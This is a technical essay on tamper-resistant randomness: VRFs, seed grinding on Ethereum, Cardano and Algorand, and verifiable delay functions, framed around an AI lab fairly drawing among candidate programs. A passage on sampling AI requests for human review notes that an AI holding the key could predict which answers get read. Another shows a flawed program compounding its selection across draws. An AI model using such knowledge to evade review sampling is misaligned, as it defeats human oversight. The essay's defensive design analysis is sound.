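If the operator knows the input before it registers a key, it can grind keys. Suppose the input for the first draw is "draw 1". The operator generates 1,024 key pairs, computes the output for each, and registers the one whose winner it prefers. This gives it ten bits of choice, and its published proof is still genuine. To prevent this, the operator must register its key before anyone can know the input. Micali and colleagues suggest publishing the key once, in a place where the owner can't change it. The rules should also allow only one key per operator, because an operator with 1,024 registered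 keys could choose among them after seeing the input. If a key leaks, its replacement should apply only to draws whose inputs nobody knows yet.

The operator can also grind the input if it can influence it. If the input is a hash of the candidate list, for example, the operator can edit the list by trial and error until it gets a result it likes. An outsider can't do this because it can't compute the result. The input should therefore include a beacon value that appears after the list is final. The rule should fix everything else in the input beforehand, including the draw number and the order of the parts.

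The key holder also learns the winner first. If the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the operator can work out every future result, much as Tipton did for his lottery drawings. If the input includes a beacon value, the operator can't work out the result until that value appears. By then the list is closed, so the operator can't rearrange the candidates. It could still tell a friend the result before publishing it, so any betting has to close before the beacon value appears.

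Finally, the operator can withhold an output it dislikes, and nobody else can compute it. An auditor will notice the missing output, because each numbered draw has only one valid output, so the operator cannot substitute another. As with commit-reveal, the rules need a deadline, a ban on redrawing and a fallback that the operator would not prefer. Some beacons instead divide the key among several holders, so that a large enough group of them can compute the output without the rest.

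### Keys designed to cheat

Pseudorandomness is guaranteed only for honestly generated keys, and only to people who don't know the secret key. The guarantee does not cover a key that an operator has designed for its own purposes.

The simplest bad key in the elliptic-curve construction is x = 0. Γ is then the curve's zero point whatever the input, so every draw has the same output. Uniqueness still holds and the proofs still pass, but the operator knows the winning number before the beacon value exists and can assign it to a favoured candidate. Auditors should always run the optional public-key check that Goldberg and colleagues include, which catches this. On one of the two curves they use, the check rejects eight bad points, including the public key for x = 0.

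Anyone would notice a repeated output, but other VRFs allow subtler tricks. In one family, the key contains a random number for each bit of the input, and evaluation multiplies together the numbers for the bits that are 1. *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions* (Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues) shows that a dishonest key holder can replace these numbers with α, α², α³ and so on. Multiplying powers of α adds their exponents, so the output depends only on the sum of the positions that hold a 1. For 128-bit inputs, that sum runs from 0 to 8,256, so there are at most 8,257 possible outputs. The most common one comes up about once in a thousand random inputs, whereas an honest key would practically never repeat an output.

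A verifier can detect the simple version of this attack. But Carnemolla and colleagues found a variant against one well-known VRF, and no efficient check can reliably detect it if a new mathematical assumption holds. Their survey covers only VRFs whose security proofs do not treat a hash function as perfectly random. None of the 20 constructions in their summary fully resists manipulation by whoever creates the key, and 13 fail even the weakest standard.

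Giunta and Stewart (2024), in *Unbiasable Verifiable Random Functions*, give a definition that rules out keys crafted to bias the output. In their example, four poker players each use a VRF to deal their own card. One player might craft a key that gives them an ace, or two might craft keys that give them matching cards. An earlier definition required only that a cheater be unable to guess a whole output in advance, so it did not rule out bias in a single bit of the output or keys with related outputs.

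The new definition describes a game in which a cheat publishes any number of different public keys and a yes-or-no question about their outputs, such as whether at least one key deals an ace. Someone picks random inputs only after this. The cheat then evaluates its keys on those inputs, and any output it fails to prove counts as blank. The VRF is unbiasable if no feasible cheat can make the answer "yes" noticeably more often than it would be with truly random outputs.

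The question must be one where a blank never makes "yes" more likely. Otherwise no VRF could qualify, because a cheating key holder could always skew the set of outputs by proving only the ones it liked. An unbiasable VRF therefore doesn't prevent withholding. It also doesn't prevent key grinding if the input is known early, because the definition assumes that the inputs come after the keys. In the earlier example, all 1,024 keys could have been generated honestly.

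Making a VRF unbiasable can take little extra computation. Giunta and Stewart show that hashing the function's result together with the input and the public key is enough, provided the hash is treated as a perfectly random function. They also offer a conversion that avoids this assumption, but it evaluates the original VRF twice and relies on an assumption from number theory. Nicholas Brandt published a simpler conversion in 2025. According to Carnemolla and colleagues, it evaluates the original VRF once and adds only general-purpose tools, such as a hash function and a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Both conversions slow the VRF down, and a laboratory that already relies on hashes for its commitments has little reason to avoid the hashing method.

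### Who holds the key

On the Algorand blockchain, each user holds their own key. Every round, a few users propose the next block of transactions and a committee agrees on one. *A Generic Sharding Scheme for Blockchain Protocols* (2019) describes how they are selected. A user signs the round's public seed together with the name of a role, using a scheme that allows only one valid signature, and hashes the signature. If the result falls below a threshold, the user gets the role. The chance of selection is proportional to how much of the currency the user holds, so splitting the money among many keys brings no advantage on average. As *Homomorphic Sortition* (2022) notes, only the selected user knows they were selected until they reveal it, so an attacker can't tell in advance whom to bribe or disable. The Cardano blockchain also uses VRFs to select its block producers.

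Algorand limits key grinding by making users choose their keys well before the seed exists. The seed becomes available only when the previous round ends, so even the key holder can't know the result earlier. A selected user who stays silent gives up the role, and the others can carry on. But a leader has some influence over the next seed, because each seed comes from the previous leader's VRF, or from a plain hash if that round ended with an empty block.

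Services such as Chainlink VRF supply random numbers to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Supra's *VRF Service Whitepaper*, from a rival provider, explains that producing randomness inside a contract is expensive. The provider therefore evaluates the VRF elsewhere, and the blockchain checks the proof. *FlexiRand*, by Kate, Mangipudi and colleagues, some of whom work for Supra, states that a VRF naturally meets blockchain games' need for unbiased, unpredictable and publicly verifiable randomness. A VRF does meet that need for the players, but a provider with the whole key sees each result first and can withhold it. *FlexiRand* itself deals with VRFs whose key is distributed among several parties.

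### A laboratory with its own key

Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference*, apply a VRF directly to AI outputs. In their proposed blockchain, miners, who compete to add blocks, answer users' requests by running public AI models. Each miner registers its public keys. To answer a request, it feeds a seed derived from the blockchain into an unbiasable VRF once for each step of the model's calculation. The VRF's outputs supply all the randomness the model uses, so the request and the seed determine a single answer. The miner also proves that it ran the model correctly. The design is meant to stop miners from reusing old calculations to save work. The same arrangement could supply the seed for Rinberg and colleagues' replay check.

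A laboratory that wants to draw one of 1,000 programs with its own key would register the key, publish the list, wait for the beacon value and then evaluate the VRF on the draw number, the list's hash and the beacon value. Unlike a plain hash of the list and the beacon value, this prevents the beacon's staff from aiming for a particular winner, but it lets the laboratory withhold the result. NIST's suggestion of mixing in a committed secret has the same advantage and drawback. If the auditor trusts the beacon, the plain hash is better, because anyone can compute the winner at once.

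An independent auditor could hold the key instead. The laboratory would publish its list, and the auditor would evaluate the VRF on the list's hash. Even without a beacon, the laboratory could not grind the list because it could not compute the results, and pseudorandomness means that outputs and proofs from earlier draws would not help it. The auditor would have to evaluate no more than one list per draw, have no stake in the winner, and keep the key secret, since a laboratory with the key could grind its lists.

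A VRF is most useful when results have to stay secret for a while, as in choosing AI requests for human review. The laboratory could evaluate the VRF on each request's identifier and review the requests whose outputs fall in the lowest 1%. Senders could not predict which requests would be reviewed. If an auditor questioned one decision, the laboratory could prove it immediately without exposing any others. The identifiers should be random strings rather than the text of the requests, because anyone with a proof can test guesses about the input. Someone other than the laboratory should assign them, because the laboratory could otherwise pick identifiers that escape review. The AI system must not have access to the key either, or it could work out which of its answers a person would read.

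## Seed grinding in proof-of-stake blockchains

A laboratory choosing one program can get the seed from someone with no interest in the result. Many blockchains instead get the seed for each draw from winners of an earlier draw, who want to win again.

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers extend one block at a time. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, people who want to add blocks lock up some of the currency, called their stake, and become validators. The software picks a validator to propose each block, with a probability proportional to stake, and proposers earn rewards and fees. (Bitcoin instead has its miners race to find a rare hash.)

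### Grinding the contents of a block

The simplest seed is a hash of the latest block. But the proposer chooses and orders the block's transactions, so it can rearrange them until the hash selects it as proposer again.

Suppose a validator holds a share a of the stake and tries g versions of every block it proposes, while everyone else is honest. After proposing a block, it loses the next one only if all g versions would give that block to someone else, which has probability (1 − a)^g. After an honest validator's block, it proposes the next one with probability a. In the long run, block production passes from this validator to honest ones as often as it passes back, so the validator's share of all blocks is a/(a + (1 − a)^g).

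With one try, a validator's share of the blocks equals its share of the stake, a. With 1,000 tries, a validator with 1% of the stake proposes 99.6% of the blocks. If every validator did the same, those with the fastest computers would win, and proof of stake was meant to end that kind of contest. A safer design takes the seed from something that proposers can't vary.

### How Ethereum makes its seed

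Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots and groups 32 slots into an epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes. Each slot has one proposer. The seed for choosing proposers comes from a running value called the RANDAO, which also helps choose the committees that vote on blocks, according to *Part 2* of eth2book.info, an online guide to the protocol.

In an earlier design, each validator committed to a secret and revealed it when proposing a block. The revealed value then became the validator's next commitment. eth2book.info calls this design clunky, partly because if the network dropped a proposer's block, everyone had already seen the secret inside it.

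Proposers now sign the current epoch number with a scheme that allows only one valid signature. The software hashes the signature and XORs the hash with the RANDAO. This works like a VRF with a registered key and a fixed input, so rearranging transactions has no effect. The proposer can only publish its block or withhold it. If it withholds the block, the slot stays empty and the RANDAO doesn't change.

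The value at the end of an epoch determines the 32 proposers for the epoch after next. Withholding a block early in the epoch is useless, because a later honest proposer will mix in a signature that nobody else can predict. But a party that holds the last k slots can work out the result of every combination of publishing and withholding, and choose among up to 2^k seeds. k colluders who reveal last in a commit-reveal draw have the same choice if the draw ignores missing values.

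Suppose a pool of validators with 10% of the stake holds the last two slots. It would expect about three slots in a future epoch, and it calculates the following results:

| Choice for the last two blocks | Slots won later | Blocks given up now | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish both | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Publish only the first | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Publish only the second | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Publish neither | 6 | 2 | 4 |

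The pool does best by withholding both blocks. It loses the rewards for each block it withholds, so it has to pay for most of its options, unlike an operator grinding seeds on its own computer.

### What manipulation is worth

Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated the most that a single manipulator could gain if all other validators were honest. They modeled this as a game in which the manipulator picks one of its available seeds each epoch. To choose well, it must weigh the slots each seed would win it, the blocks it would have to give up, and the slots it would hold at the end of the new epoch, which would let it manipulate again.

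| Share of stake | Share of blocks with the best strategy | Gain over a fair share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.001% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 6.6% |

The gains are small because a pool rarely gets to choose between seeds. A pool with 20% of the stake holds the last slot in only 20% of fair draws. When it holds only the last slot, having a second seed to choose from gives it 0.90 extra blocks on average. Holding the last two slots gives it 1.66. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the gain is about 0.22 blocks per epoch, on top of the 6.4 it would average under fair draws.

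Alpturer and Weinberg cite an estimate that a well-connected 10% staker could propose between 10.08% and 10.15% of blocks in systems like Algorand's, where each leader's VRF output is an input to the next seed. That is slightly less than the 10.19% it could propose on Ethereum. Their calculations suggest that longer epochs would reduce the gain, though rounding errors make the results less certain for epochs longer than 32 slots.

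These figures weight every block equally, but blocks now differ in value because proposers can make money by choosing which transactions to include and in what order, for instance to trade ahead of someone else. This income is called maximal extractable value, or MEV. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) extends the calculation to include it.

Alpturer and colleagues found that two features make manipulation more attractive. If a trading opportunity survives an empty slot, a manipulator that also holds the next slot can still take it, so it loses less by withholding a block. If several blocks in a row are worth more than the same number spread out, the manipulator has more reason to look for a seed that provides a run. For example, someone trying to distort a price that a lending service relies on may need to control every block for a while. The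 researchers describe these reward models as stylized, and there is little evidence so far of systematic profits from runs of blocks on Ethereum.

They also tested a fine for empty slots that rises towards the end of an epoch and when several slots in a row are empty. A large enough fine makes honesty nearly optimal in their model. But like the deposits in commit-reveal schemes, it would also punish validators whose connections failed.

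An average is also a poor measure of how likely a manipulator is to get one particular slot. Suppose a pool with 10% of the stake holds the last three slots, which happens about once in 1,000 epochs, or every four and a half days. The pool can choose among eight seeds, each with a 10% chance of giving it the slot it wants, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%.

Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025), in *Slot a la carte*, consider a more elaborate attack, in which large stakers who foresee a lucrative slot collude temporarily and manipulate several draws to get it. They conclude that Ethereum has to replace the RANDAO. Their conclusion is compatible with Alpturer and Weinberg's small percentages, because a party can gain very little on average and still greatly improve its chances in the one draw it cares about.

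### Removing other people's contributions

The colluders in Tapolcai and colleagues' model can also remove blocks that other validators have published. Cardano's technical analysis *Ouroboros Randomness Generation Sub-Protocol* describes how this works on Ethereum, drawing on an earlier paper, *Forking the RANDAO*.

Suppose the manipulator holds slots 30 and 32, and an honest validator holds slot 31. The manipulator builds a block in slot 30 but shows it only to validators in its own pool. The honest validator then publishes its block. In slot 32, the manipulator can release its hidden block with a new block built on it, creating a rival version of the chain, called a fork. If the network adopts the fork, the honest block drops out along with its contribution to the seed. If the manipulator prefers the seed that includes the honest block's contribution, it can keep the slot 30 block hidden.

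This weakens the protection an honest validator near the end of an epoch normally provides, but it is harder than withholding because other validators have to accept the fork.

### Whether anyone has done it

No analysis cited here has found anyone manipulating Ethereum's seed, though there have been opportunities. Wahrstätter (2023), in *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation*, calculated that Lido, a large staking service, could have had 16 slots instead of 7 in one epoch if it had deliberately missed slots two epochs earlier.

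Withholding leaves an empty slot that everyone can see, so regular manipulation should produce more empty slots at the end of epochs. Alpturer and Weinberg looked for this pattern in about 125,000 epochs, from September 2022 to March 2024. Validators missed 0.95% of slots overall, and the rate was not noticeably higher at the end of epochs. It was higher in the first three slots, probably because proposers had little time to react to their assignments, and slightly higher in two slots near slot 25.

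That is good evidence that no large pool manipulates the seed regularly. By a rough estimate, a pool with 10% of the stake that followed the best strategy would leave the last slot empty in about 3% of epochs, and the miss rate for that slot would be several times the average. A single manipulation to win a valuable slot would not show up in these figures. Alpturer and Weinberg also leave open whether a manipulator could profit while keeping its miss rate the same in every slot.

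### Cardano's nonce

Cardano's first proof-of-stake protocol used secret sharing to produce an unbiased seed. Its successor, Ouroboros Praos, needs far fewer messages but lets some bias into the seed.

A Praos epoch lasts five days and contains 432,000 one-second slots, about one in 20 of which produces a block. Validators use a VRF to learn privately which slots are theirs. The seed, called the nonce, develops as follows:

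1. The software records how much stake everyone has, so that nobody can move stake later to suit the nonce.
2. Each block contains a VRF output, which the software hashes together with the running nonce to get a new one.
3. After three days, the software stops adding outputs to the candidate for the next epoch's nonce.
4. During the other two days, the network settles on one version of the chain, and therefore on one candidate.
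5. When the new epoch starts, the software hashes the candidate with a value from the end of an earlier epoch to get the final nonce.

The attack happens just before the three-day mark, when a validator that controls the last x blocks can publish or withhold each one. This gives the validator up to 2^x candidate nonces. For each nonce, it can work out which slots it would win, but not who would win the others.

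Forking adds more options. Suppose an attacker made three of the last five blocks and honest validators made two. It can replace the honest blocks with a private chain of two or three of its own. There are three ways to choose two blocks and one way to choose all three, so it has four nonces to pick from. (This follows Cardano's model, which lets the attacker win a tie between chains of equal length.)

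The attacker's chances depend heavily on its share of the stake, a. The probability that it leads everyone else by N blocks at some point, counting back from the three-day mark, is about (a/(1 − a))^N. Such a lead lets it choose from at least 2^N nonces. For a 5% stake and a four-block lead, the formula gives an average wait of about 1,800 years, which matches Cardano's figure. The table applies the formula to other cases.

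| Share of stake | Average wait for a 4-block lead (at least 16 nonces) | Average wait for a 10-block lead (at least 1,024 nonces) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 years | 84 billion years |
| 10% | 90 years | 48 million years |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 14,000 years |
| 30% | 5 months | 66 years |
| 40% | 25 days | 9 months |

In Cardano's analysis, grinding becomes dangerous when an attacker holds about 20% of the stake. Longer stretches of blocks are less likely to favour the attacker, but they offer more nonces to choose from when they do. Below 20%, the lower likelihood outweighs the extra nonces. With 10% of the stake, the average number of grinding attempts is 0.64 whether the analysis considers the last 16 blocks or the last 64. With 25%, the average rises from about 9 for 16 blocks to about 1,010 for 64. Rare epochs with enormous numbers of options greatly increase these averages, so an attacker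 would usually have far fewer options than they suggest.

The attacker then has to pay for computing. Checking one nonce against the whole epoch means evaluating the VRF for 432,000 slots, which takes just under half a second on one processor. Cardano's most demanding scenario adds a second for judging how useful the result is and assumes that a processor costs one cent an hour. Trying 2^31 nonces would then cost about $8,400, 2^37 about $540,000, and 2^47 about $554 million. Trying 2^58 would cost more than $1 trillion, so computing costs rule out only the largest searches.

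Buying the stake is a bigger obstacle. In March 2025, 20% of the stake was about 4.36 billion units of Cardano's currency, worth billions of dollars, and a visible attack could destroy much of that value. However, an operator who runs pools for other people can control a lot of stake without buying it. Cardano's analysis recommends no particular remedy, but its developers have proposed making the nonce slow to compute, as the Tezos blockchain already does.

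### Bias that builds up over many draws

Cardano's calculation treats each epoch separately, but an attacker can pick a nonce that gives it more blocks just before the next three-day mark, which lets it choose from more nonces next time.

The formula for grinding block contents shows when this advantage becomes large. Suppose a validator with 20% of the stake gets two tries whenever it holds the last slot, and uses them only to win the last slot again. With a = 0.2 and g = 2, its long-run share of last slots is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.64), or about 24%. The advantage carries over but soon levels off, because both tries fail 64% of the time. With 20 tries, its share would be about 95%.

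Gaži, Quader and Russell (2025), in *Taming Iterative Grinding Attacks on Blockchain Beacons*, studied how far the bias can build up when each beacon output seeds the next. They define a beacon's natural grinding capacity, which is roughly how much choice an attacker has when the beacon starts from a perfectly random seed. They prove that if this capacity is sufficiently unlikely to be large, every later output remains hard to predict, even for someone who knows all the earlier ones.

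Very favourable epochs stay rare under seed grinding if they are rare enough with a random seed. For example, suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting such an epoch with a random seed. By the union bound, choosing among 1,024 seeds raises that chance to about one in a million at most.

Applied to Praos, the theorem shows that the nonce is secure against attackers with up to about 12% of the stake, however much computing power they have. The proof doesn't cover larger stakes, so the nonce may still be secure above 12%. Cardano's 20% figure is instead a rough estimate of the stake at which an attacker starts to have many more options in a single epoch.

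The guarantee is about smooth min-entropy, which measures a source's unpredictability in bits by the probability of its most likely value, ignoring events of negligible probability. If grinding removes b bits, any outcome becomes at most 2^b times as likely as it would be with a perfect seed. With ten bits lost, a one-in-a-trillion event, such as an attacker taking over a whole committee, still has at most about a one-in-a-billion chance. But the same limit allows an outcome with a 0.1% chance to become certain. A seed can therefore be good enough to protect a blockchain from collapse but too weak for a fair draw among 1,000 programs.

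### When an AI system's draws feed into each other

Repeated AI selection can create the same feedback through the seed or the candidate list. Suppose a laboratory draws a new version of a program every day and uses the hash of each winner as the next day's seed. The programmers can then try different comments and variable names until the hash gives a seed they favor, just as a block proposer can rearrange transactions. The laboratory can prevent this by using fresh randomness from an outside source for each draw.

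Outside randomness does not help if the winner influences the next list. Suppose a program with a hidden flaw has a 0.1% chance of winning after a clean winner, but a flawed winner fills the next list with copies of itself. If q is the chance that one flawed winner follows another, the long-run share of flawed winners is 0.001/(0.001 + 1 − q). That is 0.2% when q is 50%, 9% when q is 99%, and 50% when q is 99.9%, even though every draw is fair. With one draw a day, the first flawed winner would take 1,000 days to appear on average, so a short trial would probably miss the problem. A laboratory can avoid it by having a fixed, separately checked system write each list, so that no winner influences the choice of its successor.

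## Verifiable delay functions

An attacker can gain by withholding a value or grinding a block only if they can work out the result before the deadline for contributions. A draw can prevent this by making the last step of the calculation take longer than the time available. The last contributor then has to choose without knowing how the choice will affect the result.

Lenstra and Wesolowski (2015), in *A random zoo*, proposed a slow hash function called sloth and a protocol called unicorn, which uses it to produce "uncontestable random numbers". With a ten-minute window, a unicorn draw among the 1,000 candidate programs could work like this:

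1. The laboratory publishes the hash of its candidate list, and for ten minutes anyone can publish a value of their own.
2. When the window closes, a fixed rule hashes the list's hash and all the values together.
3. Somebody runs the slow function on the result, which takes much longer than ten minutes.
4. A hash of the slow function's output is the seed.

With a verifiable delay function, nobody has to commit to a value first. If the auditor publishes its value immediately and the laboratory waits until the last second, the laboratory will have seen every other value, but it can't find out which program its own value would select until long after the deadline. It also can't withhold its value later, because the value is public from the moment it counts.

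Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues note in *Verifiable Delay Functions* (2019) that the result stays unpredictable even if all but one of the participants collude, whereas secret sharing needs an honest majority. Cleve's limit on two-party coin flips also does not apply to Unicorn, because Unicorn assumes that an attacker can delay messages only for a limited time. If the laboratory could hold back the auditor's value until after the deadline, all the remaining values might be its own, and it could have tested them weeks earlier.

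### From sloth to a definition

The slow step in Sloth is taking a square root modulo a prime p. If p leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, the root of x is x^((p+1)/4) modulo p. For example, if p is 23 and x is 13, the exponent is 6, and 13^6 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23. Checking this root takes one squaring, since 6² is 36, which leaves a remainder of 13. With a 2,048-bit prime, finding a root takes about 2,000 squarings and checking it still takes one. Sloth chains many roots together and scrambles the number slightly between them so that nobody can merge the chain into one exponent.

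The weakness is that checking takes longer as the delay grows. At best, an auditor needs about 0.3 seconds to check a ten-minute calculation and 42 seconds to check one that took a day.

Boneh and colleagues set a stricter standard, in a paper that first appeared in June 2018. A verifiable delay function (VDF) has a setup procedure that fixes the public parameters for a chosen number of steps, t. Its evaluation and verification procedures resemble those of a VRF, but evaluation needs no secret key. The function must meet three requirements:

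- **Sequential:** evaluation takes t steps, one after another, and an attacker with many processors can't finish in significantly fewer.
- **Quick to check:** verification time grows only with a power of the logarithm of t, so a much longer delay takes little more work to check.
- **Unique:** as with a VRF, nobody can feasibly find a second output that passes verification for the same input.

A VDF is hard to build only because it must meet all three requirements at once. For example, a chain of a trillion hashes, each computed from the previous one, is slow to compute and gives a unique output, but an auditor has to repeat the work to check it. The evaluator can speed up the check by publishing intermediate values, which let the auditor check many stretches of the chain at once. With 1,000 evenly spaced values and 1,000 processors, a 100-minute chain takes six seconds to check. That is practical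 for one important draw but not for a blockchain in which thousands of ordinary computers check every seed.

### Repeated squaring

Supranational's *About VDFs* records that two practical constructions appeared in the same month as the definition of a VDF. Both square a number x T times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N, so the output is y = x^(2^T) mod N. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows how to skip steps by using more processors.

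If N is 77, x is 2 and T is 10, the successive remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so y is 16. In practice N has hundreds of digits and T can run to billions.

N is the product of two large primes, and *Poster* (Mondal, Rooparaghunath and Gupta, 2023) describes a shortcut for anyone who knows them. Since 77 is 7 × 11, that person multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60. Powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat at least every 60 steps, so only the remainder of the exponent after division by 60 matters. The exponent is 2^10, or 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4, and 2^4 is 16. The shortcut is almost as fast when T is several billion.

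A laboratory that generated N itself could therefore keep the primes, test thousands of values during the window and publish the one it preferred, and its proof would still be valid. A VDF of this kind needs a group whose order nobody knows. The order is the number of elements in the group, which is 60 in the example.

One solution is a trusted setup, in which several organizations generate N together so that none of them learns its factors. Outsiders have to trust that the organizations didn't all collude. Class groups avoid this problem. Anyone can construct one from a public number called a discriminant, and when that number is large enough, nobody knows a feasible way to compute the group's order. The discriminant can come from a public random value, so no one holds a secret shortcut.

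### Proving that the output is right

An auditor doesn't have to repeat the squarings, because the evaluator can publish a short proof. Wesolowski's version works as follows:

1. The evaluator hashes x and y to get a prime number ℓ.
2. It divides 2^T by ℓ, which gives a quotient q and a remainder r.
3. It publishes the proof π = x^q.
4. The verifier works out ℓ and r, and checks that π^ℓ × x^r equals y.

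The check works because qℓ + r equals 2^T. In the small example, if ℓ is 3, dividing 1,024 by 3 gives a quotient of 341 and a remainder of 1, so π is 2^341, which reduces to 46. The verifier computes 46³ × 2 = 194,672, which reduces to 16, the expected result.

The verifier can find r in about 30 steps when T is a few billion. The evaluator can't write out 2^T, which would have billions of bits, so it does the division bit by bit as it computes π. According to Cardano's *Ouroboros Phalanx*, this at most doubles the total work, and extra processors can share the work of producing the proof.

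To get a false y accepted, a cheating evaluator would have to find an ℓ-th root of the false output divided by the true one. Nobody knows how to compute such roots in general without the group's order, and the evaluator can't prepare for a convenient ℓ because ℓ depends on the y it claims. There is one exception when the group consists of remainders modulo N. If y passes, N − y also passes, with N − π as its proof. In the example, 61 passes with the proof 31. The evaluator could then choose between two seeds, so the rule has to treat y and N − y as the same output.

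Pietrzak's proof repeatedly halves the number of squarings to check. The evaluator publishes the midpoint u, which is what x becomes after T/2 squarings. This leaves two shorter claims, that x leads to u and that u leads to y. A hash supplies a random number r, and the verifier uses it to merge the two claims into one, that x^r × u leads to u^r × y in T/2 squarings. After about 30 rounds, only one squaring is left, and the verifier does it directly.

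Pietrzak's proof contains about 30 numbers, while Wesolowski's contains one. However, Tezos' *Randomness generation* notes that Pietrzak's is quicker to produce and needs a weaker mathematical assumption. The Tezos blockchain uses Wesolowski's proofs, and Cardano's developers chose them for their proposal mainly because they are smaller.

### How long the delay must be

An attacker may have faster hardware than the people running the draw. If an ordinary machine takes time *D* and the attacker's machine is faster by a factor of *a*, the attacker needs *D*/*a* to test one value. The draw is safe only if *D*/*a* is longer than the contribution window. With a ten-minute window and a tenfold advantage, *D* must be over 100 minutes.

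A factor of ten is a reasonable starting estimate for how much special hardware can speed up a VDF. Cardano's developers report that $1,000 chips made for the Chia blockchain compute VDFs up to five times as fast, and that Ethereum's planners allowed for a factor of ten.

If the delay is too short, an attacker can defeat it with parallel machines. They can't speed up a single calculation, but each can test a different value. The table shows what an attacker with a tenfold speed advantage and 1,000 machines can achieve in ten minutes, assuming that everyone else publishes at the start of the window and that the attacker favours one of the 1,000 programs.

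| Delay on an ordinary machine | Attacker's time per try | Tries before the deadline | Chance of getting the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 10,000 | over 99.99% |
| 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 2,000 | 86% |
| 90 minutes | 9 minutes | 1,000 | 63% |
| 101 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 0 | 0.1% |

With a delay longer than 100 minutes, a million machines would be no more useful than one. The protection disappears abruptly below that point, so the organizer should allow a wide margin. A laboratory that can wait a day for its result is safe against anyone less than 144 times as fast.

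The attacker still learns the result first. With a 101-minute delay and a tenfold speed advantage, it knows the winner about 91 minutes before everyone else. It can't change or suppress the result, since anyone can run the calculation, but it could use the information. So the right to cancel the draw, and any betting on it, should end when the window closes.

Unicorn's other drawback is that somebody has to run the slow calculation for every draw. Later designs run it only when a participant misbehaves. In Mondal and colleagues' protocol, RANDGENER, each participant generates its own N and keeps its factors secret. The participant publishes an input, then uses the shortcut to compute its output quickly. If it refuses to publish that output, the others compute it the slow way, so withholding delays the result but can't change it. Bicorn, an earlier family of protocols, also finishes quickly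 when everyone cooperates. But Mondal and colleagues point out that a participant that withholds its value in Bicorn can compute the result immediately, while the others have to wait for the delay.

### When a delay only makes each try costlier

Cardano's developers propose to use VDFs differently. Their Phalanx design would add 12 hours of computing per epoch to the calculation of Cardano's nonce, and a grinding attacker would have to redo all of it for each nonce tested. *Introducing Ouroboros Phalanx*, from Input Output, the company behind the design, calls grinding attacks "practically infeasible" under the new scheme. The specification more cautiously says that Phalanx makes grinding uneconomic at scale but doesn't eliminate it.

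Phalanx splits the 12 hours of work into pieces that take an ordinary machine about 527 seconds each, so that many validators can share it. Validators can compute their pieces in parallel, but an attacker can do the same. With 82 processors, an attacker could test a nonce in under nine minutes instead of 12 hours.

Phalanx therefore mainly raises the cost of each try. At one cent per processor-hour, the price used in Cardano's earlier analysis, a try would cost 12 cents. Testing 2^31 nonces would cost about $258 million, compared with $8,400 in the earlier analysis. However, 1,024 tries would cost only $123, so a draw among 1,000 programs needs a delay that prevents any tries.

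According to the specification, Phalanx increases the computation needed for grinding by a factor of about 10^10. This holds only if trying a nonce currently takes a few microseconds of computing. In the most demanding scenario in the earlier analysis, where each nonce takes about 1.5 seconds, the factor is closer to 30,000.

Cardano's *Introducing Ouroboros Phalanx* (October 2025) announced the design. In June 2026 the specification still had the status "Proposed". Adopting it would take a hard fork, an upgrade that every computer on the network has to install. As a side benefit, the developers expect transactions to become final 20–30% sooner because the network would have to allow for less grinding.

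### Tezos and Ethereum

Tezos has used a VDF in its validator selection since its Kathmandu upgrade in September 2022. Validators commit to random values in one cycle and reveal them during the first 400 blocks of the next. The software hashes the revealed values into a provisional seed, which is the input to a class-group VDF that requires 2.4 billion squarings. At 200,000 squarings a second, this would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Anyone can submit the VDF's output, and the first to submit it correctly earns a small reward. The final seed is a hash of the provisional seed and that output.

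If nobody submits an answer before the cycle ends, Tezos uses the provisional seed, which the last validators to reveal may have biased. This fallback keeps the blockchain running, but the protection against bias depends on at least one correct answer getting into a block. To defeat it, an attacker would have to keep every correct answer out for the rest of the cycle. Nomadic Labs, which helps develop Tezos, wrote after the upgrade that no other blockchain was using a VDF to generate randomness.

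Ethereum's developers also planned to add a verifiable delay function, so that the last proposers in an epoch would have no choice over its seed. They wanted special hardware that would make honest users nearly as fast as any attacker, and a function suited to that hardware. Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari (2022) proposed a candidate, MinRoot, which chains roots modulo a prime, as sloth does. They also offered rewards for research into attacks on it.

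In April 2023, the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the blockchain's development, invited researchers to Lyon for three days to analyse MinRoot. They found that an attacker with enough processors could compute the roots faster than the designers had assumed. One attack uses the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots. The attacker can prepare a table of the roots of small primes, then use many processors to search in parallel for a way to write a new number as a product of those primes.

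The attack needs a great many processors, so it doesn't mean that anyone could have beaten MinRoot cheaply. But the safety condition requires a figure for the attacker's advantage, and the designers no longer had a reliable one. In *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, the foundation's cryptographers, Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues, acknowledged that building a working VDF had proved difficult. Ethereum still uses the RANDAO without one.

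### What learning the result early is worth

Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, ask how long a delay must be to make an attack unprofitable. Suppose an attacker's machine is δ times as fast as an honest one and costs c dollars a second to run. It computes a VDF with a delay of T seconds in T/δ seconds, which costs cT/δ dollars. If knowing the result early earns the attacker V dollars on average, the attack is unprofitable only when T is at least δV/c.

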